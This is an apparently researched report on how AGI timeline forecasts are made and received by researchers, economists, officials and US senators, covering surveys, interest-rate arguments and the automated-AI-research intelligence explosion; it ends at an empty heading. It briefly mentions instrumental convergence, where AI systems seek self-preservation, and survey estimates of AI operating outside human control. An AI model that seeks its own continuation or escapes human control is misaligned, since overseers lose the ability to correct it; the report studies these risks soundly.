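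Ord divided one of Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts by US presidential term to show what a wide forecast means for an official. The forecast gave a 28% chance that AI would match top human experts at virtually every mental task during the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later terms. An administration that planned only for the most likely term, the next one, would ignore the 28% chance that AI would reach this level while it was in office.

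If AGI forecasts are unreliable, that is no reason to expect AGI early. A reader who discards a worthless forecast of 2030 goes back to the date they believed before, which might be 2080. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict AI. That is a reasonable rule for deciding who must justify a law, but it isn't evidence about when AGI will arrive.

### Planning without a date

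Sarma and colleagues, who compare AGI forecasts to defence planners' scenarios, ask how the US government should prepare for several possible futures, including ones with very early AGI. Others have already written scenarios for this purpose, such as the five in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, which range from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. Officials can use them to look for policies that would work in all five.

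RAND's researchers recommend basing different policies on different signals. They distinguish between when an AI system first has an ability, when people widely use it, and when it changes the economy. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

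Security policy should respond to the first of these moments, because a model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a threat before anyone sells it. Governments should keep supporting research whatever the forecasts, because stopping and starting is expensive. Help for workers can wait until job losses or falling wages are measurable, but governments have to build the programmes beforehand, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislation and administration.

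They also want agencies to decide in advance what would make them reconsider a plan based on late AGI, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically, because AI has already passed many striking thresholds without much change in policy, and people argue afterwards about what each one means. This caution is sensible, but officials can easily ignore a trigger that commits them only to think again. Companies also own the data on how much AI research is automated, so the government may not know when the share has passed 50%.

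Language models wrote most of the RAND report's prose. The researchers gave GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 outlines and direction, then checked and revised the drafts many times. They found invented citations, outdated information and overstated claims, and each of the four authors reviewed every reference. The published version still contains the misreading of full automation of labour, though people make this mistake too. The report's recommendations can be judged on their reasoning, but readers should take survey results from the surveys themselves.

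### Who checks the forecasters

Sarma and colleagues sharply criticize the forecasts their own approach relies on. They note that single teams or individuals built most of the influential models, whereas climate science has many competing groups. They want independent researchers to rebuild models such as Ajeya Cotra's, vary the inputs to see which ones change the predicted date, and develop competing models with different assumptions. They also want reviewers whose job is to construct cases in which a forecast fails.

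They think forecasting institutions should be independent of the companies whose progress they predict, and two episodes with benchmarks show why. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who had contributed learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, and the version it released was substantially different. Forecasts extrapolated from such scores may partly reflect the companies' efforts to look good.

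### Forecasts that change the outcome

AI forecasts, unlike weather forecasts, can affect what they predict. A forecast of early AGI, for example, can attract money and researchers that bring AGI sooner. Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasts to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. The semiconductor industry adopted it as a target, and Gordon Moore said it had become more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up.

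An early date can also encourage governments to race. In policy exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the US government's usual procedures. Sarma and colleagues add that recommendations varied widely with how participants defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Real officials might be more cautious, but the exercises show how an assumed date can shape policy before anyone knows whether it is right.

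Forecasts can also prevent what they predict, which makes them hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2032 if governments do nothing and a 20% chance if they restrict development. A forecaster who thinks the two responses are equally likely should publish:

0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 20% = 30%

An official who reads this forecast as the chance of AGI if the government does nothing will underestimate that chance. If the government then restricts development and AGI doesn't arrive, the forecaster may seem to have raised a false alarm. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking for a separate forecast under each policy, which here would give the official 40% without restrictions and 20% with them. This is their most useful proposal, because an official needs to know how a decision would change the chance of AGI.

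### When the probability matters

The two RAND principles, planning for several futures and linking forecasts to choices, are easier to apply with a simple calculation. If a measure costs *C* and prevents damage worth *B* when AGI arrives early, it is worth taking when the probability of early AGI, *p*, satisfies:

p × B > C, or p > C / B

The numbers below are invented. "Early" means by 2032, the amounts are in billions of dollars, and neither measure has any benefit if AGI arrives later.

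| Measure | Cost | Benefit if AGI is early | Worth taking above | Net value at 10% | Net value at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team to test AI systems | 1 | 50 | 2% | +4 | +19 |
| Limits on training the largest models | 20 | 100 | 20% | −10 | +20 |

An official who gives early AGI a 10% chance and one who gives it 40% should both fund the testing team, because any probability above 2% justifies it. They should disagree about the limits on training, since 10% is below the 20% threshold and 40% is above it. A better forecast is valuable only for the decision about training limits, and only if it could move one of them across that threshold.

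The government may also be able to prepare the limits and impose them only if a warning sign appears. Suppose that preparation costs 1, and that the sign would appear 80% of the time if AGI is early and 10% of the time if it isn't. Limits imposed after a warning come later, so they prevent damage worth only 60. The net value of this plan is:

p × 0.8 × (60 − 20) − (1 − p) × 0.1 × 20 − 1

Preparing and waiting is worth +0.4 at a probability of 10% and +10.6 at 40%. The first official should choose it, since it is slightly better than doing nothing and much better than imposing limits now. The second should impose limits now, which is worth 20. With these numbers, preparing and waiting is the best of the three choices for probabilities between about 9% and 26%. Triggers for reassessment are therefore most useful to people with middling probabilities, and only if the warning is fairly reliable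 and comes early enough.

The result depends at least as much on the benefit as on the date. If limits on training prevented damage worth 30, they would be justified only at probabilities above 67%, and both officials should reject them. If they prevented damage worth 500, the threshold would be 4% and both should accept them. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) similarly separates the probability of each timeline from the good an action would do if that timeline came true.

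The formula also fails if someone assigns the benefit an enormous value. At a value of 100,000, a 0.02% chance of early AGI would justify limits on training. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that appeals to catastrophe can justify almost any amount of precaution. Officials should be suspicious of any calculation in which the stakes are so large that the probability no longer matters.

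### Cheap steps and costly ones

People who disagree about when AGI will arrive can still agree on measures that don't require much confidence in a forecast. Sarma and colleagues recommend technical expertise inside government, the capacity to test AI systems, better tracking of AI's abilities and forums for international coordination. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) brought members of Congress and experts together to discuss such "no-regrets" steps. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keep its long-term options open. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. The reader who objected to their essay reasonably added that the policies should also help if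 the risk is high.

These steps risk little mainly because a government can reverse them. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2050, officials can close a testing team or give it other work. Restrictions on research are harder to undo, because nobody can recover the lost years of work or even count the discoveries people would have made. Sarma and colleagues also warn that badly designed regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can concentrate power in a few laboratories by discouraging open development.

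A drastic measure needs a much stronger case, but the case needn't depend on an early date. Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that he supports a moratorium on superintelligence, although his median date for transformative AI is 2038, because, he argues, humanity hasn't shown that superintelligence would be safe or that anyone has a legitimate right to create it. If he is right, the case for a moratorium is much the same whether superintelligence is five years away or thirty, and an earlier date won't persuade someone who rejects his view of the danger. A later date does leave more time to negotiate a moratorium.

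Cheap measures can also be too slow. Sarma and colleagues concede that if AGI arrives in the next few years, many of the institutions they recommend won't be ready. Ord thinks governments should hedge against early AI while also working on institutions and treaties that may take many years. A testing institute that needs four years to recruit its staff is a sensible investment if AGI arrives around 2035, but it wouldn't be ready if AGI arrives during the current presidential term, which Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28% chance. An administration that takes that chance seriously also needs measures that work within months, such as giving its existing security experts access to new models before the companies release them.

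## How do AI researchers, economists and other scholars receive futurist timelines?

Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, asked why policymakers act as though AGI were close when most people who study AI doubt it. His main evidence, however, was a survey that didn't ask when AGI would arrive. Many scholars distrust futurists' timelines, for different reasons. Some expect a later date, and some doubt that today's methods will lead to AGI. A third group, the only one that dismisses the forecasts, thinks "AGI" is too vague or too self-serving an idea to forecast at all.

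### What the AAAI survey asked

The survey came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the society's president, Francesca Rossi, chaired a group of 24 experienced researchers who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 on a report covering 17 topics. They also surveyed 475 people; 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies, according to a forum post by van der Weij.

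One question asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI. "Unlikely" or "very unlikely" was the answer of 76%. This is a judgement about a method, and it leads to a late date only if a better method is also far off. Suppose a researcher gives current approaches a 20% chance of ever producing AGI, and a 10% chance of doing so by 2035. She also sees a 20% chance that somebody will find a new approach and build AGI with it by 2035. If the two are independent, her probability of AGI by 2035 is:

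1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 28%

She belongs to the 76%, yet her timeline is fairly short. Some researchers hold both views. In the Cybernews poll, 66% thought AGI was at most five years away and 52.4% thought it needed a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% thought both.

It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. The Decoder lists weaknesses that the panel found in existing systems, including poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning and no structured memory for past events. If a company fixes these by adding parts to a language model, researchers will disagree about whether the result is a new approach or scaling.

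The 76% probably isn't a share of all 475 people either, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions about. AAAI (2025) reports that only 31% chose the topic on robots and other AI with a body. Most of the percentages for the ethics topic are exact multiples of 1/160, so about 160 people probably answered that one. If the AGI topic drew a similar number, the margin of error on the 76% would be about seven points either way. That would still be a clear majority, but only of the people who chose to answer questions about AGI.

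Given a choice, 77% of respondents put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of pursuing AGI directly, while 23% preferred the direct pursuit. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 could easily agree with the 77%. TechSpot also reports that 70% opposed halting AGI research until it was fully safe, and that 82% wanted AGI to be publicly owned even if a private company developed it. These opinions suggest that the people who hold them take the possibility of AGI seriously.

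### Field's survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) came closer to measuring how many experts set AGI aside. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and received 111 replies. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The group columns below show average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

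| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

At least 19% of respondents agreed with the statements in both the first and last rows, that AGI is too distant to worry about and that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks. So people who doubt the timelines don't always dismiss the danger.

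The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is large, but the safety researchers' averages come from very few people. Each of those averages is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the group had seven members. Most of them came from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field was also affiliated with.

Field found that the experts fell into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. For example, 63% had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. (The abstract says 21% had heard of it, but by this count at least 37% had.) Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. That might help,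 but the experts' lack of worry could also explain their unfamiliarity, since a person who thinks AGI is a century off has little reason to read about AI safety.

Even the 42% were not necessarily dismissing timelines, since calling AGI "too far away" is itself a rough forecast. Researchers who think forecasting timelines is meaningless are probably less likely to answer a survey about it, and about nine in ten of those Field contacted didn't reply, though perhaps mostly because they were busy. Surveys like these therefore can't measure how common outright dismissal is.

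The AAAI report suggests that academics have usually responded to futurist timelines with silence. AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much, and before the recent boom many people in machine learning avoided even the phrase "artificial intelligence". They learned to leave speculation about the future to others, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The report calls this a "general aversion to futuristic speculation", but adds that a good number of leading academics have recently broken with it. A professor who has never mentioned a date for AGI may just be following professional habit.

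### Objections to the idea of AGI

Some scholars object to AGI itself, regardless of when it might arrive. Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues made the fullest case in a 2025 paper, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, which describes six "traps" that researchers fall into when they treat AGI as the field's main goal. Salvaggio, a co-author, gives his own account of these traps.

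The "illusion of consensus" matters most for timelines. Salvaggio follows a conversation about AGI between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI. They first describe AGI as something that can do basically anything a person can do at a computer, only better. They then narrow and broaden the definition several times before settling on systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio thinks that description would fit a calculator. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described AGI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, describes it as a system that can turn $100,000 into $1,000,000.

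The other traps are about research and politics:

- "Supercharging bad science" happens when researchers take a system's impressive output as proof of a theory of intelligence. A bridge that bears weight, Salvaggio writes, doesn't show that bridges understand gravity.
- "Presuming value-neutrality" means treating AGI as a purely technical goal, although people disagree about what it should be for.
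- In the "goal lottery", money and available data decide what researchers pursue, whether or not it is useful.
- "Generality debt" is the habit of postponing hard decisions, for instance about the climate, in the hope that AGI will make them.
- "Normalized exclusion" leaves out people whom AGI would affect, such as trade unions.

The authors recommend more specific goals, more varied approaches and a wider range of participants.

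The complaint about definitions is a good reason to ignore a forecast of "AGI by 2030" that doesn't define AGI. It applies less to LEAP's question, which states what share of which tasks a system must do, how well, and at what cost. The remaining traps are reasons not to *aim* for AGI. Even if those reasons are all sound, AGI could still arrive in 2030, because the companies are aiming for it anyway.

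Other critics treat forecasts of early AGI as marketing or ideology. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, writes of an "AGI mythology" and argues that the promise of imminent AGI skews many debates about AI's effects on society and makes the industry's present course look inevitable. Fortune (2025) noted that company heads' predictions help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into computing hardware and energy. In a 2024 article, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres traced the pursuit of AGI to overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and traced those movements to twentieth-century eugenics.

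The AAAI report takes the suspicion about marketing seriously but raises the question of whether a company really benefits from telling people that its product may end humanity. Suspect motives make a forecast weaker evidence, but they can't show that its date is wrong. The critics' argument is strongest as an explanation of why some forecasts get so much attention, since investors and journalists have more use for a prediction of 2027 than for one of 2080.

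### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose basing policy on probabilities of extinction, set out their own expectations in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay of April 2025. They use "normal" to compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate several steps that forecasts often merge. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and whole organisations reorganise their work. Each step has its own limit on how fast it can happen. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they had redesigned their factories. In medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous, regulation and the need for reliability slow adoption further. A laboratory could therefore announce AGI without much changing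 that year. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued elsewhere that AGI isn't a milestone, because no level of ability would bring sudden economic effects by itself.

This is a forecast of slow change, so they disagree with futurists about AI's effects more than they dismiss futurists' forecasts. In late 2025 they and members of the AI Futures Project published a list of points they agreed on. Both sides accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built and deployed in the near future. They disagreed mostly about whether that would happen soon.

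AI research is the hardest case for the normal-technology view because most of the usual barriers to adoption are low there. The company that builds a system is its first user, the work is mostly digital, and nobody has to persuade a hospital or a regulator. Anthropic reported that in August 2026, AI completed 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. That is much faster than electricity spread through factories. However, the figure is a company's measurement of its own product, and it comes from the industry where adoption should be easiest.

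### What interest rates imply

Economists more often ask how much AI will add to output than when AGI will arrive. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is the best-known cautious answer. He calculated that AI would profitably affect about 4.6% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, within ten years, and cut the cost of those tasks by about 14.4%:

4.6% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

This is the total productivity gain over the decade, and he thought even that might be too high. However, he took the list of affected tasks from studies of the AI available around 2023, so his estimate is based on the assumption that AI won't become much more capable and isn't evidence for it.

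Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish tried in 2023 to infer a timeline from financial markets. They looked at real interest rates, the rates that borrowers pay after inflation. People who expect AI to make them far richer in twenty years have less reason to save today, and people who expect AI to kill them have less reason still. Either belief should make savings scarcer and push interest rates up. In a standard economic model, the real interest rate is:

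*i* = *ρ* + *m* + *θg*

Here *ρ* is people's impatience, *m* is the yearly chance that everyone dies, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and *θ* measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With impatience of 1%, growth of 2%, *θ* equal to 1 and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth would jump to 30% a year in twenty years' time, a thirty-year loan should pay an average of:

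(20 × 3% + 10 × 31%) / 30 ≈ 12.3%

When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish wrote, the US government could borrow for thirty years at a real interest rate below 2%. They concluded that either AGI was not close or the markets were making a huge mistake.

Critics usually object that bond traders may never have thought about AGI, in which case their prices contain no information about it. The economists reply that anyone who had thought about it could then make a fortune by betting on higher rates. But such a bet might take a decade or more to pay off, and few believers in early AGI can borrow enough to move a market worth trillions. The model also ignores that people who fear AI will take their jobs may save more, which would push rates down.

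The argument also has trouble with uncertainty. In a world where AI has made everyone rich, an extra dollar is worth very little, so investors value a bond almost entirely for what it will pay if the boom doesn't come. A modest chance of a boom therefore hardly affects the rate. The same model gives these figures:

| Chance of a boom in 20 years | Thirty-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
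| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

Nobody could distinguish a 0.3-point rise in interest rates from the ordinary effects of government borrowing and central bank policy. Low rates are decent evidence that investors were not confident of AGI within twenty years, but they are compatible with a one-in-ten chance, which would justify a good deal of preparation.

In a 2025 paper, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi examined how US bond yields moved, rather than how high they were, around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model like the one above, this means investors came to see both explosive growth and extinction as less likely. Perhaps each release fell short of what some people had feared or hoped for. The sample covers only those two years, so it is weak evidence of what investors believe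 after the progress of 2026.

Economists have since begun to study questions closer to those futurists ask. Halperin co-wrote two papers in July 2026 on whether AI that improves itself could cause explosive growth. In one of them, Halperin, Tom Davidson, Anton Korinek and another colleague find that it could in principle, even if some research tasks remain hard to automate, provided that software and hardware research are both automated fast enough.

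### The intelligence explosion becomes respectable

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the AAAI, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI, including the "nature and timing" of its successes. The panel's chairs reported in 2009 that its members were generally sceptical of an intelligence explosion, an idea I. J. Good proposed in the 1960s. In September 2026 Horvitz, by then Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and 21 others published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, which urges governments to prepare for one.

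The other authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in AI; Andrew Barto, a pioneer of machines that learn by trial and error; the economist Korinek; and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). The reference list includes *AI 2027*.

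The paper gives no date for AGI. Its claims about timing concern the automation of AI research, and they vary in strength. According to the abstract, AI is on track to automate most of this work within a few years, "and possibly all of it". The main text presents full automation in that period as a possibility to take seriously. The summary published by GovAI, the research organisation where one of the lead authors works, attributes that possibility to "some experts". The only specific date, mid-2028 for projects that last months, comes from extrapolations that the authors call tentative.

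Whether automation would lead to an explosion depends largely on a quantity called the returns to research effort, or *r*. In the usual version of the model, doubling the total research effort so far doubles the efficiency of AI software *r* times. Once AI does all the research, more efficient software also means more researchers. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the speed of progress by:

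2^(1 − 1/*r*)

If *r* is 0.8, each doubling slows progress by 16%, because new ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows. If *r* is 1, the speed stays the same. The paper cites estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research, which would make progress 12% to 39% faster with every doubling. It calculates that if *r* stayed in that range and there were no other obstacles, progress would be ten times as fast within about 18 months.

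Several constraints could slow or prevent an explosion in AI progress driven by software alone. Experiments need computing power, and the limited data suggest that such an explosion is impossible if those experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. The supply of internet text won't support even the present rate of progress after 2028. Training a leading model can take three months or more. The paper acknowledges that it has no direct evidence about how much such slow steps would matter, and that productivity gains haven't yet reached the level needed to start an explosion.

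Toby Ord studied the same feedback loop and was more cautious about its most extreme form. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth can't shoot up towards infinity unless the time each loop takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. For example, if every new generation of AI required a three-month training run, there could be only four generations in a year, however capable each one was. Growth could still be faster than exponential.

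Researchers can support the joint paper without expecting a very short timeline. In June 2026 Hinton told Fortune (2026) that AI would close the gap with Albert Einstein, "maybe not in the next few years" but probably within twenty. Yann LeCun, who is often grouped with Hinton and Bengio as a "godfather" of AI, took no part in the paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. He had told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that simply scaling up language models would not lead to human-level AI.

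The change since 2009 is still considerable. A scholar can no longer dismiss the intelligence explosion as something only amateurs and science fiction writers discuss. But the 22 authors signed because they agreed, and several work for AI companies or organisations that study extreme risks from AI, so they aren't a representative sample of the field. Nor can we tell from the signatures how many researchers would have refused. The paper shows that serious people hold this view, but the AAAI survey remains better evidence of what AI researchers in general thought, at least in early 2025.

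### Weak evidence for both sides

Some effective altruists accuse their own movement of trusting a minority of experts over the majority. They cite the 76% figure from the AAAI survey and the later dates in ESPAI, and argue that people in futurist circles mostly hear early dates because those are more exciting to repeat. This is partly true. When van der Weij posted the AAAI results on LessWrong, he said he hadn't seen anyone else post them.

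Their opponents reply that these critics don't follow the majority either. One critic put the chance of AGI before 2033 at well under 0.1%, whereas ESPAI's respondents in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. This critic also regarded all AGI forecasts as guesswork. Opponents objected that someone who believes no good survey exists should stop citing expert opinion against futurists. The critic partly agreed, and began to doubt even the 76% figure, since respondents may have had different ideas of AGI. But the critic reasonably added that a person can ignore every survey date and still think futurists should study why so many researchers doubt language models.

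If ESPAI is too sensitive to wording to support "AGI by 2047", it is also too sensitive to support "most experts think AGI is a century away". Enthusiasts use the survey selectively when they quote its 2047 date for HLMI and leave out its 2116 date for full automation of labour. Sceptics are also inconsistent when they call forecasting guesswork and then quote the 76% as proof that AGI is far off.

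Equal standards don't mean that every answer should move a reader equally, however. Suppose that academics' habit of caution makes most of them say "far off" whatever the truth. A majority would say so 85% of the time if AGI really is far off, and 70% of the time if it is near. A reader who starts with a 25% chance that AGI is near should then respond as follows:

majority says "far off": odds of 1/3 × 0.70/0.85 ≈ 0.27, or about 22%

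majority says "near": odds of 1/3 × 0.30/0.15 ≈ 0.67, or 40%

With these invented numbers, the expected answer lowers the estimate by only three points, while the surprising one raises it by fifteen. The AAAI's account of the field's history suggests that academics lean towards caution, so their doubts should move a reader less than a clear change of mind would. Company scientists lean the other way, so their support for the joint paper is less informative than support from professors with no stake in an AI company.

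## How do officials, politicians, the press and the public receive futurist timelines?

In a 2026 survey of 111 American national security professionals, a group one might expect to be among the hardest to persuade, the median respondent expected AGI in 2032. That is ten years earlier than the date AI researchers gave for high-level machine intelligence in the latest ESPAI, and eighteen years earlier than the LEAP experts' date for AGI. Most of the respondents already worked on AI, so it is much less clear whether other officials agree.

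### The national security survey

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report the survey in *AI and the Future of National Security*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They sent 350 invitations, mostly through their professional networks, and participants suggested further names. The team collected answers from 30 April to 15 July and offered $150 for 30 to 50 minutes' work. Of the 111 people who finished, 87% had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Almost half of these had served in the Defense Department.

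The sample is weak evidence about the typical general or diplomat, since 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy. The researchers acknowledge that it may over-represent people who think AI is important. This bias comes from who receives an invitation and who accepts it, so the sample size can't prevent it. In the foreword, however, Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, the institute's head, write that they chose the sample size to avoid bias in either direction.

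Around 89 respondents (80%) expected AGI by 2035. The share of everyone invited who would have agreed depends on the 239 who didn't take part:

if none of them agreed: 89 / 350 ≈ 25%

if all of them agreed: (89 + 239) / 350 ≈ 94%

Even the lower figure shows that a fair number of people who have held serious government jobs accept early dates. But it doesn't show that most national security officials expect AGI soon, especially as the 350 weren't randomly selected.

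The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported the survey. In 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The think tank says its funders don't determine its conclusions, and nothing in the results suggests otherwise. But two of the four authors work for the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, so organisations that forecast AI or campaign about it helped produce the main evidence on how officials see such forecasts.

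| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| When will AGI-like systems emerge? | Median 2032; 63% said by 2032, 80% by 2035 |
| When will superintelligence follow? | Median 2038; 20 people said never |
| How likely is AI to be operating outside human control within ten years? | Median 33%; the middle half ranged from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe killing over 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10% |
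| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | A majority said below 1% |

The survey defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The definition includes no test and no limit on cost, so some respondents may have pictured something much easier to build than LEAP's AGI.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that these timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project's model and Metaculus's question on weak AGI. A comparison with LEAP's superforecasters, whose median is 2047, would have shown less agreement. The agreement is also weak evidence that the timelines are right, because people who work on AI policy have probably read the forecasts their answers resemble.

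The last two rows of the table show that respondents could expect AGI soon without sharing the worst fears that often go with that view. Most expected it within ten years, but most also put the chance of extinction below 1%.

The Institute for Security and Technology's own web page, *AI and the Future of National Security*, misreports one of the answers. It states that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but 33% was the median respondent's estimate of the probability that this would happen. LEAP's report had similarly confused a probability with a share of the panel.

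### Hype and complacency

Asked what the national security community least understands about AI, one respondent to the survey wrote that policymakers are "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Others complained that senior officials lack technical knowledge, that the government can't test AI systems independently, and that companies can exploit these gaps to shape policy.

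The most common complaint, though, was that officials underestimate the pace of change. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one respondent wrote. The same department can make both mistakes, because officials who can't judge technical claims may believe a salesman's exaggerations and also miss real advances. Better technical staff would help with both, whereas trusting all forecasts less, or more, would make one of them worse.

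Several respondents rejected AGI as a basis for policy, and some accused companies of manipulating its definition to attract investment. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call this group a "vocal minority" but don't say how large it was. The comments were optional, so nobody can use them to calculate what share of officials dismiss AGI or what share think their colleagues fall for hype.

Of the respondents, 39% were confident that reliable warning signs would precede AGI and 39% were sceptical. This matters for any official who hopes to ignore timelines for now and act when the signs appear.

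### Shorter forecasts as a reason to plan

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, heard a more cautious response to timelines at a forum in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. About 80 people attended, including two Democratic members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu. The federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports that participants noted that AGI forecasts had been unreliable since the field began, and some warned against basing policy on any one date. Several added that experts' timelines had nevertheless kept getting shorter. Participants broadly agreed that the uncertainty strengthened the case for planning early.

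These participants sensibly used the forecasts as a sign that something had changed rather than as a source of exact dates. But they overstated the trend, because forecasts have not shortened consistently. The ESPAI date for full automation of labour moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022.

The forum had the same limitation as the survey. The Future of Life Institute was a partner and funded it, and people who think AGI is nonsense had little reason to attend. The organisers also promised not to attribute remarks to individuals, so outsiders can't tell whether the members of Congress shared the view about planning or only listened to it.

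### Eye-rolling

People who take AGI seriously often say that officials used to dismiss it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay published by Marine Corps University, describes "eye rolls from policymakers" and strategists who until recently could snort at AI futurists. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told senators in 2024 that people in policy debates often treated human-level AI as science fiction or marketing. At the Federation's forum, participants mentioned the view that AGI is too incoherent or too distant to deserve policymakers' attention.

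These accounts are believable, but they are all anecdotes. Most come from people arguing that AGI deserves more attention, who have a reason to remember the scoffing. None includes a count of how many officials reacted this way. An official who rolled his eyes in 2019 may also have been rejecting the date, the idea of AGI or the manner of the person describing it.

### What senators do with a forecast

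Congress has been hearing AGI timelines for at least ten years. In 2016, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told senators that AGI was probably 10 to 100 years away, as Sam Altman, the company's head, later reminded them in written testimony. That range was so wide that it gave them almost nothing to act on.

In July 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told a hearing that the future of AI "is not science fiction or fantasy", according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. He went further at a hearing on 17 September 2024, saying that AGI in 10 or 20 years was no longer far-fetched and that "one to three years has been the latest prediction" before his committee, according to the lightly edited *Transcript* published by Hendrix (2024).

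A few minutes later, Toner testified that many people inside the leading companies thought they might reach AGI in 10 or 20 years, and that some believed it could be as close as one to three. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, said someone could plausibly build AGI in as little as three years. Witnesses had submitted written testimony, so Blumenthal may well have taken his figures from it. If so, he presented a disagreement among insiders as a change over time, with 10 or 20 years as the old forecast and one to three as the new one.

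Toner herself told the senators that she didn't know how long they had. She recommended measures she thought would be useful whether or not powerful AI came soon, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers. Blumenthal already had a plan that included licences for companies developing high-risk AI and an independent oversight body. He repeated the early date mainly to create urgency for that plan, so his repeating it is poor evidence of how firmly he believed it.

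The senior Republican at the hearing, Josh Hawley, didn't dispute the date either. He said the executives who had made rosy predictions to the subcommittee always seemed to have a significant financial interest in them, and he welcomed witnesses who had less to gain. This is a reasonable way to judge a witness, although former employees can have motives too.

### Hinton's year

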